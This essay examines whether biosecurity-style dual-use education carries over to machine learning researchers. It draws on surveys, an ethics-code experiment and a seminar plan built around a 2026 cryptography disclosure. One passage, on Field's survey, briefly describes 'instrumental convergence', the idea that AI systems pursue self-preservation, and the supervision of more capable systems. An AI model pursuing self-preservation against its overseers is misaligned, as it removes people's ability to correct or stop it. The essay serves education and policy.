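The social scientists Claire Marris, Catherine Jefferson and Filippa Lentzos think dual-use education is worthwhile as part of a larger strategy, but they object to how its supporters usually present it. In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, they argue that such programmes put too much emphasis on scientists' responsibility for preventing misuse and too little on the institutions around them. They also think the programmes portray scientists as "naive dupes" who hand dangerous knowledge to villains. They take the phrase from Caitríona McLeish and Paul Nightingale, who interviewed British scientists and found them much more willing to help with biosecurity if they were treated as guardians.

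This is a fair criticism of a lecture that begins with how little scientists know, but less so of the seminars, where the moderators mostly asked scientists for their reasons and learned from the answers. The moderators still knew the policy facts better, so the two sides were never equal.

The point about institutions is harder to answer. The moderators did bring up research funding, and the role-play includes a police officer, a public health official and a government scientist. *Fostering the Biosecurity Norm* also says that teaching needs support from funders and publishers. But seminars cannot remove the career pressures that Greene and colleagues found, and scientists who learn to recognise a dangerous result still work under them.

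Marris and colleagues also argue that biosecurity policy neglects tacit knowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make biological weapons, and studies of its failure stress how hard the practical work was. State weapons programmes also needed teams with different skills to get from research to production and testing. If so, a course that presents a published paper as a recipe exaggerates the danger from people who lack these skills, and may distract from those who already have them. American investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to Bruce Ivins, a biologist who worked for the US Department of Defense.

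Seminar participants touched on the need for practical skill when they argued about how hard papers are to replicate, but a lecturer should probably cover it in the lesson rather than wait for someone to raise it. Published methods can still do harm, because some practical knowledge can be written down, as Marris and colleagues accept, and synthetic biologists are explicitly trying to make biology easier to engineer.

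### Rappert's doubts about assessing single experiments

Much dual-use teaching prepares scientists to decide whether the risks of a particular experiment outweigh its benefits. Rappert came to doubt that anyone can do this reliably. In *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, he points out that reviewers rarely find a problem. Nature's publisher received 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, flagged 28 for dual-use potential and rejected none for that reason. In early 2012, the US National Institutes of Health counted 785 projects that used especially dangerous pathogens or toxins, and classed ten as dual-use research of concern.

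One explanation is that scientists do not recognise dual-use work. In that case, better teaching should lead them to report more projects, and the number of reports would be a useful measure of whether teaching changes conduct. But Rappert gives reasons why well-trained reviewers might also find very little. Reviewers usually take the benefits of research for granted but want evidence of the risks. A single paper rarely adds enough to existing knowledge to look dangerous. To estimate the risk properly, a reviewer would have to guess who might use the result, for what weapon, when, and against what defences.

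The dispute over H5N1 bird flu illustrates the difficulty. In late 2011 the US advisory board on biosecurity recommended removing details from two papers on how the virus could become able to spread through the air between ferrets. A few months later it reversed its decision, citing new information, though it split 12 to 6 on one paper. A dissenting member complained that the board had been looking for a way out of a difficult situation. The board's procedure could not settle the matter because it gave no method for weighing risks against benefits.

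Rappert suggests reviewing whole lines of research, and starting earlier. The 2005 papers on the 1918 influenza virus followed a long series of funded, published studies, so funders could have asked where the work was going years before a journal received the results. He also wants reviewers to state their assumptions about who has to prove what, and to involve a wider range of people, including the public. One national biodefence establishment told him that it preferred dialogue and professional judgement to a comprehensive calculation.

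He notes that teaching material also concentrates on individual experiments. His own seminar did so too, opening with the mousepox study, although its questions about funding led towards the larger issue. A course based on his later view would spend less time on whether the Australians should have published and more on how a research programme gets started, who pays for it and when someone could still change its direction.

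## How far does the approach carry over to machine learning researchers?

Few machine learning researchers have drawn directly on Dando and Rappert's work. In a 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Miles Brundage and others asked how best to educate AI researchers about the responsible use of their technology. A year later, Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone considered what machine learning could borrow from fields such as biosafety and computer security, and warned that a practice may not work even in the field it came from. That warning applies to dual-use education, because after twenty years there is still little evidence that such teaching changes what biologists do.

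The clearest link is in research on language technology. In *Thorny Roses* (2023), Kaffee, Arora and colleagues cite a 2013 article by Masamichi Minehata, Dando and others on educating life scientists, and agree that researchers should learn about misuse as a core part of their training. But they point out that many people who build language tools never get formal research training, so university courses would miss them. Dando and Rappert had less reason to worry about this, because few people do advanced biology without a degree and a laboratory.

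*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) proposes four practices and puts education first because the others depend on it. Righetti and Boulanin want lecturers to cover misuse in core engineering courses, for instance when a class is designing a robot for a particular purpose, and not only in a separate ethics course. They also suggest that lab heads hold seminar discussions and invite outsiders such as social scientists. This is close to what Dando and Rappert did, but Righetti and Boulanin cite neither of them. Boulanin works at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), so the idea may have come from arms control more generally.

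Righetti and Boulanin contrast robotics, which has little guidance on misuse, with biology, which they describe as strongly regulated. But the British biologists in the seminars knew little about misuse even though they complained of too much regulation, so rules alone would probably not make roboticists aware of it.

### What machine learning researchers know

The closest thing to Dando and Rappert's findings is a small survey by Kaffee and colleagues, who advertised an anonymous questionnaire on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists from April to June 2022. Of 256 participants, 48 completed it, mostly academics in Europe and North America. The questionnaire included a definition of dual use, so it could not show how many people already knew the term.

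Of the 48 respondents, 77% thought dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Kaffee and colleagues also asked what respondents did to prevent misuse. The most common answer, given by 32%, was that they did nothing. Another 23% said they chose tasks they believed were hard to misuse, but didn't explain how they could tell. Only 37.5% felt positive about the support their institution gave them.

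These respondents could at least name ways to misuse their work, such as manipulating people or helping governments spy on them, whereas nobody in the British biology seminars explained how biology might help someone make a weapon. But people interested in the subject of misuse were more likely to finish a survey about it. If other machine learning researchers are like these 48, a class could spend less time persuading them that misuse is possible and more on what to do about it.

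*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) studied a related gap in knowledge. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Of these, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Similarly, 58% had at most heard of "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Both terms are about AI systems behaving badly, not people misusing them, so the survey doesn't measure awareness of dual use, but it does show that people can be expert in machine learning without knowing much about research on its dangers.

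Field also gave each participant one of four short readings, chosen at random, including a news article as a baseline. None had a significant effect on participants' opinions. Only 87 people got past this stage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but it gives no reason to expect a short reading to change researchers' opinions much.

Some teaching is now aimed at this audience. SIPRI and the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) have developed educational materials with AI practitioners since early 2023, according to UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025). Their modules cover how governments regulate AI and the tools developers can use to reduce risks. SIPRI describes a two-day workshop in Tallinn for 18 students, and UNODA's *How can STEM education help future AI practitioners engage with risks* (2025) describes another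 in New York, where researchers, teachers and students discussed how to fit dual-use risks into science and engineering degrees. In July 2025 the two organisations published a handbook for lecturers and individual readers. As with the Education Module Resource, lecturers can use the handbook, but universities don't have to. UNODA gives no figures on how many courses have adopted it or what students learn.

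### A test of a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a rare experiment on whether a code of ethics changes decisions. It tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing's largest professional society. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just become lead developer at a company. About half read a short version of the ACM code and had a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then decided what they would do in 11 situations, most of them based on real dilemmas that developers had described online.

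The code made no significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for either students or professionals. It still made none when McNamara and colleagues left out students who had barely looked at it. The samples were small, and participants reported only what they intended to do, so the study does not prove that the code is useless. Participants had also just been handed the code and had not discussed it or helped to write it, but codes introduced that way were Dando and Rappert's main worry.

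One of the situations resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated pollution tests. None of the nineteen students who recognised the story would have built the software, while the other students were significantly more willing to build it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that familiar cases might influence developers more than a code of ethics does. This is encouraging for seminars built around a case, but the study did not randomly assign students to learn the story, and those who follow such news may be more careful anyway.

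### A seminar on the December 2026 cryptography announcement

A recent event would make a good opening case for a one-hour seminar modelled on Dando and Rappert's. On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, did not share the weaknesses.

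As with the mousepox experiment, researchers doing legitimate work had found something that might help an attacker and had to decide whom to tell. The Australian researchers published their result, but the audience here will not know what the companies found. The moderator should say so at the start and discourage guesses about the details, since machine learning researchers might try to work them out.

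| Question | Likely reply | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Should the companies have published their methods? | Not until people can protect themselves | When would it be right to publish, and who should have the details until then? |
| Should they have announced that the weaknesses exist? | Yes, or nobody will hurry to replace the old systems | How much does it help an attacker to know there is something to find? |
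| Days earlier, Anthropic published other AI-assisted findings about cryptography. Why publish those and not these? | Those were not dangerous in practice | Who in your group would make that judgement, and who would check it? |
| Should anyone have looked for weaknesses at all? | Someone else would have found them anyway | How much later, and what could defenders do with the time? |
| Who should decide what happens to such a finding? | The people who understand it | If you found it here, whom would you tell tomorrow? |
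| Could someone misuse what your own group releases? | Our work is too general, or too minor, to matter | What could a stranger do with your code that they couldn't do with the paper alone? |

The replies are guesses based on what biologists said and on the surveys above. Six questions leave less than ten minutes for each, so the moderator should drop one if the conversation is going well.

Asking about the announcement serves the same purpose as Dando and Rappert's question about *New Scientist*. Most people will probably agree that the methods should stay secret for now, which could end the discussion. They are more likely to disagree about who is entitled to know that a problem exists.

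The inevitability argument will probably come up when the moderator asks whether anyone should have looked. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) gives a careful version of it. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully but should not slow down. She says that cryptography is trustworthy because people keep trying to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The moderator should mention that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

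If someone makes this argument, the moderator can ask whether it also makes secrecy pointless, since rivals who will soon make the same discovery don't need the companies' methods. A good answer is that secrecy only has to last until people have replaced the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, so a delay of even a few months would help. The moderator can then ask what the companies should have done if no replacement had existed. The Australian researchers were closer to that position, since they could not fix the problem by asking everyone to install something new.

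Another useful follow-up question is when anyone could have decided differently. The companies tested their models' cryptographic abilities before release, but by then they had already trained the models, so a discussion of the test alone would miss the earlier choices.

The question about participants' own work should come late, and the moderator may want to let people answer on paper. After pilot interviews, McNamara and colleagues concluded that people might not be comfortable discussing their own ethical decisions face to face. If time remains, the group could suggest what a code of conduct should say about such a finding.

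### What is the same in both fields

Machine learning researchers also have more reason to release their work than to think about its risks. Righetti and Boulanin note that roboticists have no incentive to assess risks before they upload software or present a paper. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, respondents mostly considered misuse while planning a project or writing it up, and less often after submitting the paper. Neither team measured career pressure directly. In a company, the pressure may come from a product launch instead of a journal, so a moderator should ask about both.

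The inevitability argument is just as familiar. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". The argument is weaker for the most capable models, which only a few organisations can afford to train, than for work that many groups could do with standard methods. A teacher should therefore ask how many other groups could do a particular project this year, rather than whether progress in general is inevitable.

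### No treaty to teach from

Dando and Rappert could point to the BTWC, but AI has no equivalent treaty. SIPRI reports in its 2026 yearbook that many international discussions of AI and security are still exploratory and focus on agreeing terms and identifying the main concerns. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and, according to Righetti and Boulanin, still disagree widely about which uses to rule out.

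A course for machine learning researchers therefore has to cover a mix of rules rather than start from one agreed prohibition. These rules include export controls, European requirements to consider foreseeable misuse, and the BTWC itself, which still applies if someone uses AI to develop a biological weapon. Students also need to discuss where the limits should be, since in many cases nobody has set them. Officials are still writing the rules, so it would be worth inviting them to these discussions to hear what researchers think is workable.

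The BTWC also gave education a regular place on a diplomatic agenda, whereas teaching about AI depends more on grants, such as the European Union's funding for the UNODA and SIPRI programme. Conferences could provide steadier support. Kaffee and colleagues wrote eight questions for conferences to add to their ethics checklists, including whether the author's institution has provided training on misuse. If many authors answered no, universities might start offering such training.

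### Code and models are easier to reuse

Tacit knowledge, which some biologists thought made publishing fairly safe, offers less protection when researchers release working code or a model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Righetti and Boulanin describe a theoretical paper as less "misuse-ready" than mature software. Ukrainian drone makers, for instance, have built attack drones with Betaflight, an open-source flight control program.

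The difference is one of degree. Righetti and Boulanin acknowledge that badly documented code can be hard even for experts to reuse. Practical skill still matters when the harm happens outside the computer, because good advice from a model about a pathogen does not give the user hands-on laboratory skill.

A class that only debates whether to publish a paper would leave out much of the decision machine learning researchers face. They could publish the paper but withhold the weights, release a less capable version, or give access only to people who identify themselves and explain what they want the model for. Students should practise choosing between these options and consider what they could do if they later regretted a release, since they cannot recall weights that strangers have already downloaded.

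This teaching should also reach the engineers who maintain open-source software, many of whom never write papers or take a university course on research ethics. Training sessions at conferences and material on the sites where they share code might reach some of them. The people who run these sites could also check risky uploads. Righetti and Boulanin note that bioRxiv and medRxiv, which host biology and medical papers before peer review, screen submissions for biosecurity or health risks, whereas arXiv, which many machine learning researchers use, has no comparable screening.

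### Nobody can list all the uses

The Fink committee could name seven classes of experiment that deserved review. Such a list is harder to draw up for a general-purpose model, which might write software, translate a leaflet or help someone commit fraud. The 48 people surveyed by Kaffee and colleagues worked on 180 different tasks between them, and the harms they named varied widely even within one research area.

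Kaffee and colleagues' checklist includes questions about whether anyone could use the work for surveillance, for military purposes, to oppress people or to manipulate them. The answer to all four is probably yes for a capable language model, so these questions will not help a reviewer decide which models need attention. Kaffee and colleagues intend the checklist only as a starting point, and it may work well for a narrow tool.

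With general-purpose systems, it would be more useful to teach researchers to ask what a model makes much easier, how they could test this, and what they would do if the result were worrying. They would also need to repeat the tests as people found new ways to use the model. Machine learning researchers often cannot judge the answers alone, because it takes a cryptographer to recognise a serious weakness in cryptography and a biologist to recognise dangerous advice about a virus. To give students the means to answer these questions, classes should include people from other departments, and institutions would have to pay for specialists and computing time.

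### The most advanced work is in companies

Dando and Rappert could find many of the scientists they wanted to reach in university departments. Working through universities would miss many of the people who build the most capable AI models, because they work for companies. The cryptography case began with unreleased models that outsiders could not examine, and the companies decided, in consultation with the US government, what everybody else would learn.

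A seminar inside a company would need to include the people who decide on releases as well as the researchers, much as the discussions Plemmons and colleagues studied included each laboratory's head. But employees may be reluctant to criticise a planned release in front of the manager responsible for it, and a promise of anonymity in publications would not protect them from that manager. A company could hold one session for staff alone and another with managers, both with an outside moderator.

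The teaching should also cover what to do when a colleague or manager dismisses a concern, including whom to tell and what an employee may lawfully disclose. Encouraging people to raise concerns without giving them a safe way to do it would be irresponsible, so the company needs a reporting channel that bypasses the team whose work is in question.

Dando and Rappert struggled to find hosts for their seminars, but the management of an AI company could require all its researchers to attend one during working hours. The company could also change its release procedure in response to what the researchers said, whereas no university department could change procedures for the whole of biology.
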